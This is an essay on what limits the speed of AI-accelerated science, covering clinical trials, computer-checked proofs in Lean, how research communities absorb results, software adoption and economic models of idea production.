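- Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, treats a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI helped choose the protein it acts on and design the molecule, and the company took about 18 months to get from one to the other. In a 2025 report on 71 patients, the 18 on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average over 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo lost 20. The trial was too small and too short to show whether patients live longer.
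- Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, succeeded in two phase 3 trials that the company announced in December 2025. Its designers relied heavily on simulations of molecular physics, so not everyone would call it an AI-designed drug.
- REC-994, which Recursion's AI had picked out as a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, showed encouraging trends on brain scans after a year. Recursion dropped it in May 2025 because longer follow-up didn't confirm them.

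Trials can test psoriasis drugs quickly because the disease shows on the skin and patients improve within months. Zasocitinib's success is therefore good news for diseases of this kind, but weaker evidence about treating dementia or ageing.

### Ways to get an answer sooner

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. Covid-19 vaccines support this. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July 2020, planning to recruit tens of thousands of people. By mid-November they had counted 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, and American regulators authorized the vaccine in December. But the trial was also fast because the vaccine took effect within weeks and the epidemic was causing many cases. A drug that prevents dementia 20 years later could be just as effective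 and still take decades to prove.

Doctors can shorten that wait with a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that changes early and stands in for the outcome patients care about. For HIV, the amount of virus in the blood shows within weeks whether a treatment is working. Surrogate endpoints failed for two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, which suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors assumed that this would prevent sudden deaths, but in a trial reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

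Regulators in the United States can approve a drug early based on a surrogate and ask for confirmation afterwards. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) looked at 46 such approvals for cancer treatments from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, further trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20 of them. AI might find better surrogates by combining many measurements, but each new surrogate must still be checked against real outcomes. Its first use in a disease therefore requires either a long wait for those outcomes or old data that include both the measurements and the outcomes.

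An adaptive trial can drop a failing drug, add a new one or stop early as results come in, according to rules set in advance. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several Covid-19 treatments at once in ordinary hospitals. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and results announced in June showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the patients who received it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those who didn't. Few other trials have recruited thousands of patients so quickly or needed to follow them for only four weeks.

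Looking at the data repeatedly also makes a false positive more likely. If a drug does nothing and researchers test for an effect five times during a trial, each time at the 5% level, they will wrongly find one about 14% of the time. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Even so, trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate it, because they are more likely to stop when the results happen to look unusually good.

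Regulatory reform that only speeds up paperwork would save less time than its supporters sometimes suggest. Instant decisions would save 1.3 years out of 10.5. Dropping phase 3 would save another 3.3 years, but in the 2011–2020 figures only about half of the drugs that entered phase 3 went on to approval. Without phase 3, patients would get the good drugs sooner, along with a similar number that would have failed. Many patients with a fatal disease and no treatment would accept that, but it would be a bad trade-off for a pill that millions of healthy people take for years.

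### Networks that a computer can check

In some parts of mathematics, computers both search for a result and check it, so neither step has to wait for a laboratory. A simple example is the degree–diameter problem, which asks how many points a network can have if each point connects directly to at most d others and any point can be reached from any other in at most k steps. With d = 3 and k = 2, the answer is ten. For most larger values nobody knows, and mathematicians maintain a public table of the largest networks found so far for 126 combinations of d and k. Finding a larger network can be very hard, but to check one, a computer only has to count connections and measure distances.

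DeBardeleben found 192 record replacements in the table's log for 2026 up to 7 October, affecting 80 of the 126 combinations. The burst coincided with the arrival of new AI-assisted systems for mathematics, but he cautions that this doesn't prove AI caused it. The log omits some earlier advances, so it may exaggerate the contrast with previous years. A few enthusiasts with conventional programs and enough computing power could also replace many records. The count doesn't measure the size of each improvement, since a network with one extra point counts the same as a much larger one.

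### What a Lean proof establishes

Checking a mathematical proof used to require an expert to read it. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that the way greengrocers stack oranges packs them as tightly as possible. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*, twelve referees spent four years checking it and declared themselves 99% certain it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check every step, a project that lasted from January 2003 to August 2014.

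To check proofs by computer, mathematicians now mostly use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof as code. A large program translates the code into elementary logical steps, and a small one, the kernel, checks each step. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, so an AI can try thousands of flawed arguments before finding one that passes. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written other versions of the kernel in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

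The kernel can't tell whether the theorem is the one people had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a statement about differences that means something else entirely, and the kernel will accept it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions to ask about any proof that someone has checked in Lean:

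- Is the formal statement the right one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the Mathlib statement, and several kernels accepted it. Xataka reports that one kernel took 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads.

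That is very fast for a problem that had been open for 167 years. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge himself doesn't yet fully understand the proof, so mathematicians have a verified answer but are still waiting for an explanation they can use.

AI also helps with the laborious work of writing proofs in Lean, which weakens the claim that faster reasoning only lengthens the queue of results waiting to be checked. Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents finished the formalization in 11 days, and that Buzzard compiled their 13 million lines himself.

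### 722 manuscripts

Without a formal proof, checking mathematics still takes as long as people need to read it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public, arranged in 372 groups of results. DeBardeleben notes that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service.

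OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, and OpenAI revised 14 others. Three out of 722 is a low error rate, but it includes only the errors people found in the first day.

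By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about the results without formal proofs. If each manuscript took two weeks to check, one specialist would need about 15 years to check 400. The backlog could shrink because many specialists can share the work and OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs.

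Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Those failures don't affect whether a proof is correct, but people need them to judge how capable the model is. Lean also can't check claims about how an AI found a proof. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's reply that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

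### Where the Navier–Stokes claim stands

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys them can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that it can (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in a piece of the same title, its agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17.

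De Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community had since run their own checkers on the proof and that it had passed. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page written version was technically correct but had learned little from it.

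On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its model may have found two different proofs. The Lean version therefore has strong support, but it doesn't show that the paper is correct, so people have to check the paper separately. Superinteressante also reports that people are still debating whether the proof answers the original question.

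An official verdict will take much longer. The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance, and at least two years must pass after publication. The institute therefore can't award the prize before September 2028.

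Two related claims have had less scrutiny. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper arguing that a fluid can reach infinite speed even when nothing pushes it from outside. Their proof depends on a numerical calculation they had not yet released. In October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but kept it private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Other mathematicians can't properly check either result until they have all of it.

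### Gravitational waves

A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations can't show that real water behaves as they predict. Testing a theory about nature takes measurements, and sometimes the necessary instrument doesn't exist yet. In 1916, Einstein predicted gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that moving masses produce. Twenty years later, he and Nathan Rosen submitted a paper arguing that the waves didn't exist. A referee found a mistake, and within months Einstein had corrected the argument, which he published elsewhere. Finding out whether the waves were real still required measurements.

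In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders, but other laboratories couldn't reproduce his results. Astronomers found good indirect evidence in the 1970s, when they saw two stars spiralling towards each other at the rate Einstein's theory predicted. Nobody detected a wave directly until 14 September 2015, when the American observatory LIGO recorded one that changed the length of its four-kilometre arms by about four billionths of a billionth of a metre, hundreds of times less than the width of a proton.

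A better thinker might have shortened the 99 years between Einstein's prediction of gravitational waves and LIGO's first detection of one. LIGO depends on lasers, and Einstein had described the physical process behind them by 1917, yet nobody built one until 1960. But LIGO still had to be built and improved. Construction began in 1994, and the first version ran from 2002 to 2010 without detecting anything. Engineers then spent years replacing most of the equipment to reduce the noise, and only the improved detectors were sensitive enough to pick up the wave.

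## How research communities absorb new results

Gregor Mendel published the basic laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists largely ignored them, and hardly anyone used them to design an experiment until three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Even a correct result speeds up later research only through absorption, which means that other people notice it, trust it and build on it. All eight researchers in the Vienna survey saw absorption as a limit on the speed of progress.

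### Noticing and trusting

According to *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, Eugene Garfield, who pioneered the indexing of citations, thought scientists overlook important papers that they can't connect to well-known facts. His examples were Mendel and Karl Jansky, who founded radio astronomy. Such delays may be common in some fields. *Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research* reports that most of the influential early climate papers it examined gained recognition late. Such studies can only include papers that people eventually noticed, so nobody can count the good results that remain overlooked.

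A research community can take as long to trust a new result as to notice it. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked stomach ulcers to a bacterium, when most doctors blamed stress and excess acid. An American expert panel did not recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients until 1994, partly because the treatment had to be tested in trials and partly because doctors had to be persuaded. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* uses the stress theory as an example of an error that became accepted wisdom. Such errors can waste years of effort and large amounts of grant money.

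Researchers trust a claim sooner when outsiders can check it easily. Channing and Ghosh credit much of the progress in predicting protein structures to CASP, a recurring competition with common scoring rules. The organizers use proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so contestants can't look up the answers. When AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020, specialists had good reason to believe the result months before they could read the full method.

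### More papers, the same hours for reading

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, who each write 2 papers and read 200 a year. The average paper then has 100 readers, a tenth of the field. If the field grows to 100,000 researchers with the same habits, the average paper still has 100 readers, but that is only a thousandth of the field. If AI then triples the number of papers each researcher writes but not the number they read, the average falls to 33 readers.

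Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this shortage of attention can slow progress in two ways. First, overloaded readers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors stay close to famous work and avoid ideas that don't fit. Second, new ideas that arrive in quick succession can keep one another from spreading. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. A grain dropped on a pile at rest can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when grains fall quickly, many small avalanches interfere with one another and none spreads far.

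They tested this on 90.6 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, in 241 subjects. They looked at how much the list of a subject's 50 most-cited papers changed from one year to the next, how quickly new papers reached the top, and how often papers were "disruptive". A paper scores as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the older work it drew on. Their statistical fits give these values:

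| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's top-50 ranking and the next | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | Under 1 year |
| Papers that disrupt more than they develop | 49% | 13% |
| Papers among the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

In large fields, the list of most-cited papers changes little. When electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, while the share going to the bottom half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. Few new papers joined the most cited, and those that did got there almost at once, rarely through a gradual process of readers finding them in other papers' references.

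Large fields are often old, and an old field might settle on a canon for good reasons. To separate size from age, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself over time and controlled for the calendar year in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. A tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. By comparison, the values in the table imply a rise of about 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so size may explain only about a third of the pattern. Individual electrical engineers also cited the most famous papers more often as their field grew, which suggests that younger people with different habits weren't the only cause.

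Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes, and that a fixed canon doesn't prove stagnation. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet the field has advanced enormously. The paper describes a way to measure protein, and people cite it because they used the method. The disruption score also has problems, such as rating AlphaFold as not disruptive.

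The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) describes the theory that overcrowding slows a field's progress as very plausible, but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can test on its own, such as CRISPR and deep learning. These spread quickly because they help whoever adopts them, even if nobody else in the field uses them. If Amodei is right that new tools drive most of the progress in biology, overcrowding may hold back theories more than it does the discoveries he cares about.

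### Production without progress

In July 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this reasoning to AI in the essay *Could AI slow science?* They began with the observation that scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but by the available measures progress has stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. Speeding up the writing of papers, they argued, is like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

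Several kinds of evidence suggest that scientific progress has not kept pace with funding. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the vast growth in funding. Staša Milojević counted the distinct phrases in paper titles and found that the number stopped rising in the early 2000s. Matt Clancy found that the share of Nobel-winning work published in the 20 years before the prize fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015.

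Clancy's figures may reflect slower discovery or slower recognition. They could also arise if discoveries became more frequent, because each science prize can go to at most three people a year, so more deserving work means a longer wait. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that every measure is flawed. They think progress has clearly slowed relative to the money and people put in, but they are less sure how its overall pace has changed.

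They gave three more reasons, besides scarce attention, why AI might make things worse:

- Errors. AI tools are easier to use than to use correctly. Mistakes in applying machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI found no clinically useful tool. Other researchers often can't check such work. Of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data, 93% didn't.
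- Bad theories that predict well. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their predictions accurate by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths. AI could similarly help a field get good predictions from a wrong theory.
- Lost understanding. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other people left the subject, although plenty of interesting questions remained. His proofs were hard to follow, and newcomers expected little credit for explaining them.

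The astronomical example is more complicated than that, because Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre, used epicycles too. Kepler's elliptical orbits later gave much better predictions than either Copernicus's system or the old Earth-centred one, and in 1610 Galileo saw Venus go through phases that the Earth-centred system couldn't produce. Better data and better predictions helped to overturn the wrong theory. An AI that predicts well could help in the same way if people compare its predictions with those of rival theories.

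One reader objected that the essay discusses AI similar to the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts it criticizes are about future systems that may be very different. This is a good reply to the point about errors, because better systems should make fewer mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe projects that use AI to find flaws in published papers, and in mathematics, a Lean check already rules out most errors in a proof. But the objection does little to answer the argument about attention, because a better AI produces more results worth reading. When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day, mathematicians had more than they could absorb, even if every proof was right.

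### What happens to scientists who use AI

The largest study of AI's effect on science supports part of this argument. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify papers that had used AI from the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The version that *Nature* accepted covers papers from 1980 to 2025. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample. The AI in these papers is mostly older machine learning, since the chatbot era covers only the last few years of the data.

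Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it took an estimated 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for the others.

The results were less encouraging for science as a whole. Hao and colleagues used another language model to place papers in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together. AI papers had a 4.63% smaller spread in this space than equal-sized samples of other papers, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", in which many people build on one popular result but not on each other's work. The best explanation they found is that AI draws researchers towards topics with plenty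 of data.

The gains to individuals don't show how much AI helped them. Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. Scientists who publish more papers are also more likely to have used AI in at least one. If 0.75% of all papers used AI at random, someone with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of at least one AI paper, and someone with 5 papers would have a 4% chance. The study's career analysis sorts scientists by whether they ever published an AI paper, which would make AI users look more productive even if AI had no effect.

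The 4.63% narrowing applies to AI papers, which are less than 1% of the total, and not to science as a whole. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which could bring them closer together in a space built from their text. Comparing AI papers with papers that share another popular method would show how much of the narrowing is specific to AI.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more favourable results: papers using AI were more novel on average and more cited. The results depended heavily on how researchers used AI, and papers that closely integrated it into their own field did especially well. Both findings could be true, since individual papers can be more novel than usual while the papers together crowd into fewer areas.

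### Code that nobody uses

Software offers a clearer view of what happens between producing something and having people use it, because developers record nearly every step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and measured the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

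| Output | Gain from autocomplete | Gain from agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Changes submitted for review | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10% | 20% |

Together, the two kinds of tool raised commits by about 140% but releases by only about 30%, so most of the gain didn't reach users. Agents that work on their own brought the total gain in commits to 180%, but Demirer and colleagues didn't measure the agents' effect on releases, because agents can't publish a release directly. The fair comparison with the 30% is therefore 140%. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer attributes the gap between commits and releases to firms still using workflows designed before AI, in which people review and approve each step.

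The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. The share that received fewer than ten ratings in that period rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users never found them. The second explanation would mean that app stores have the same problem as large scientific fields, where new work can go unnoticed.

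Some of this gap may close. Thirty weeks is a short time to finish a product, and newer tools take on later stages of the work, such as preparing changes for review. The study also left out software that companies write for their own use. But it gives a rough idea of how poorly an increase in papers might measure an increase in useful knowledge.

### Forty years to electrify a factory

An invention changes what an economy produces only after firms, regulators and users have changed how they work. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until around 1920.

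The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that electricity raised manufacturing productivity only after owners redesigned their factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts on every floor, so its owners packed the machines around it. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and built single-storey factories laid out in the order of the work. This took new buildings, cheaper electricity and engineers who knew how to use it. Productivity growth in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power station opened.

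Computers were also slow to raise measured productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. Regulators can add further delay. Until 2016, for example, American businesses usually needed individual permission to fly small drones because there were no general rules for them.

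A fixed delay in adoption postpones acceleration but doesn't end it. If people always use the technology of 20 years ago, the technology in use improves as fast as the frontier did 20 years earlier. Faster growth widens the gap between the two. With growth of 2% a year, the technology in use is at 67% of the frontier's level, and with growth of 10% it is at about 15%. Adoption causes a stall only if there is a limit to how many changes firms and regulators can handle each year, however many inventions are waiting.

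### Machines that read each other's work

These limits mostly come from human readers, and machines could read far more. Five million papers of 10,000 words each contain 50 billion words, which would cost $50,000 to read if a machine could read a million words for a dollar. The machine would also have no career reason to cite famous papers or hide its failures, unless people trained or rewarded it to do so.

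Human absorption might then stop being a bottleneck for knowledge that serves only further research. Mathematics is already closest to this. As soon as the proof checker Lean has accepted a theorem's proof, other machines can use the theorem in their own proofs, even if no person understands why it is true. Thurston would have objected that mathematicians want understanding, not a list of true statements. He may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but an engineer can use a theorem without understanding its proof.

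Outside mathematics, machines would still have to work out which results to trust, because reading every paper doesn't reveal which positive results are false. A network of machines that builds on unchecked claims would spread errors faster than people do. Machines might also concentrate on the same ideas more than people do. Thousands of copies of one model, trained on the same literature, could share a bias toward famous ideas and all choose the same next experiment. Their designers could make them explore different directions, but it's too early to know how well this would work in a research community of machines over many years.

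Faster reading helps much less when a decision needs public consent. In 2000, scientists announced Golden Rice, a rice genetically modified to supply vitamin A. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024 after opponents challenged its safety. Some of the delay was technical, because the first version contained too little vitamin A. But much of the dispute was about who should bear the risk and who had the right to decide. An AI could run better safety studies and answer objections sooner, but farmers, voters and judges would still need time to decide.

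The same applies where the law requires a responsible person, such as an engineer who approves a bridge or a doctor who prescribes a drug. People could change those laws to let machines decide, but that change would itself need public consent. Research teams also need permission to try a treatment on patients, plant a modified crop outdoors or switch on an experimental reactor, so in those fields public consent affects both how fast machines get new data and how soon people benefit from it.

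## Why each further discovery tends to cost more

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. By 2014, chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to keep up that pace. A discovery may make later ones easier, because researchers have a new tool, or harder, because fewer easy problems remain. Economists describe the balance between these effects with an equation, which also shows under what conditions machines that do research would make growth explode.

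### The idea production function

The idea production function relates the growth of knowledge to research effort and to the knowledge already held:

dA/dt = α · S^λ · A^(1−β).

- A is the level of technology or knowledge, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- S is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- α is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is ½, they make only 1.41 times as much, for example because they duplicate one another's work.
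- β measures how quickly discoveries get harder as knowledge grows.

Existing knowledge can help or hinder new discoveries, so *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) lets the exponent on existing knowledge, A, be positive or negative. Existing knowledge helps when β is below 1, which makes the exponent positive. When β is above 1, the same effort adds less to A as A grows.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

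g = α · S^λ · A^(−β).

In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had grown greatly without any rise in the economic growth rate, and proposed the version with a positive β.

If β is positive, technology (A) grows at a steady rate only when S^λ rises as fast as A^β, where S is research effort. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort. In steady growth, it is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If r is 0.3, each doubling of technology requires about ten times as much effort as the last, since 2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10.

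If effort stays fixed, growth slows but never quite stops. With β at 3 and growth starting at 1.5% a year, the rate halves after 22 years and falls to 0.27% after a century.

### When technology supplies its own researchers

Now suppose that machines do the research, and that their research effort rises in proportion to the level of technology, so that S = cA. The growth rate becomes

g = αc^λ · A^(λ−β).

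If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as technology improves. If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and growth slows down, even though the machines keep getting better. The table shows how many years each doubling of technology takes when λ is 1 and growth starts at 2% a year:

| r | β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 29 | 21 | 15 |
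| 1 | 1 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| ⅓ | 3 | 75 | 300 | 1,200 |

In the first row, technology would become infinite in year 100. The earlier model of explosive growth, dA/dt = A², is the extreme case in which β is 0 and discoveries never get harder. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion therefore holds only if machines can improve themselves and their research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

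The threshold is lower if a growing economy also builds more machines to do research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives an example in which growth explodes when r plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1. That exponent measures how strongly output responds to more machines and buildings. If it is 0.4, an r above 0.6 is enough. If machines did all the work in the economy, the exponent could approach 1, and almost any positive r would be enough.

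### Bloom's measurements

The best-known attempt to measure these quantities is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Companies report research spending more often than headcounts, so the paper usually estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending by the wages of highly educated workers. For diseases, it uses years of life saved per publication or clinical trial instead.

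The 2017 version, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, gives these results. Where there is a range, the two ends come from different ways of counting research. The last column assumes that λ is 1, so r is 1/β:

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18× | 18× | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5–23× | 12–52× | 0.14–0.22 |
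| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2–6× | 4–12× | 0.15–0.27 |
| Deaths from all cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5–14× | 1.2–5× | – |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5–24× | 5–25× | – |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23× | 41× | 0.29 |

The 18-fold figure for chips depends on which spending counts as chip research, and other reasonable choices give figures from 8-fold to 26-fold. Research productivity did rise in a few cases. In cotton it rose if research on pests and weeds is included, and in cancer it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling steeply. But the decline is widespread, and What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews other studies that also find it.

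Economists measure technology across the whole economy by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. By this measure, American research productivity halved about every 13 years. An r of about 0.3 implies that if research effort only doubled each time technology doubled, growth would fall by about four-fifths with each doubling.

Chips have by far the highest r, even though their research productivity fell quickly. It fell because companies expanded research so fast, and that expansion brought growth of 35% a year. Naam's example of Intel fits this pattern, because the workforce behind each doubling grew, but slowly compared with the power of the chips. If chips could do all the research needed to improve chips, an r of 5 would imply explosive growth until the technology reached a physical limit. The true r may be lower, because the estimate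 is based on researchers' wages and largely misses the ever cheaper computers that chip designers also used.

### What counts as an idea

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Alexey Guzey, Rischel and colleagues criticized how Bloom and colleagues defined an idea. For chips, Bloom and colleagues treated an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues calculated productivity as if each idea added a fixed number of transistors instead. Chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers, so by this definition research productivity would have risen 64,000-fold.

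They also objected that Bloom and colleagues switched units between fields, measuring medical progress in years of life, which rise along a fairly straight line, but progress in chips and crops in percentages. If researchers choose a unit in which progress looks steady, measured research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a similar question about why this measure of difficulty should be the benchmark.

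These critics are right that the paper doesn't count ideas in the everyday sense. Bloom and colleagues wrote that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is still the right question for anyone who expects exponential or explosive growth. Outside computing, it also matters much less whether progress is measured in percentages or in gains of fixed size. While American productivity roughly tripled, research productivity fell 41-fold measured in percentages and more than tenfold measured in gains of fixed size. Corn yields about doubled over the period, so research productivity in corn fell at least sixfold by either measure.

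Guzey and colleagues also argue that narrow case studies are weak evidence about invention as a whole, since transistors replaced vacuum tubes and some new field may replace transistors. Economy-wide figures include new fields but depend on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. It certainly reflects much besides invention. As Erdil and colleagues note, American total factor productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, and nobody attributes that fall to a loss of technical knowledge.

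When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data, they also found that research effort and productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. They couldn't rule out, at the usual level of significance, that research effort had no effect on productivity. Assuming that it had some effect gives an r of about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. The low r for the economy is therefore plausible, but it depends on an assumption that the data barely support.

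The simplest way to estimate r, dividing the growth rate of a technology by that of research effort, can also mislead. For the chess program Stockfish, it gives 2.4, well above 1, the threshold for explosive growth. A statistical model fitted to the same records gives 0.83, although the uncertainty is large enough that r could still be above 1. Estimates for AI software are even less certain, and many have ranges that extend both below and above 1.

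### Have papers become less disruptive?

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) mentions another explanation for the decline: new technologies have become less disruptive, while research remains as efficient as before. The main evidence comes from a 2023 study in *Nature* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the same disruption score as Chu and Evans, which falls when later papers cite both a paper and its references. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

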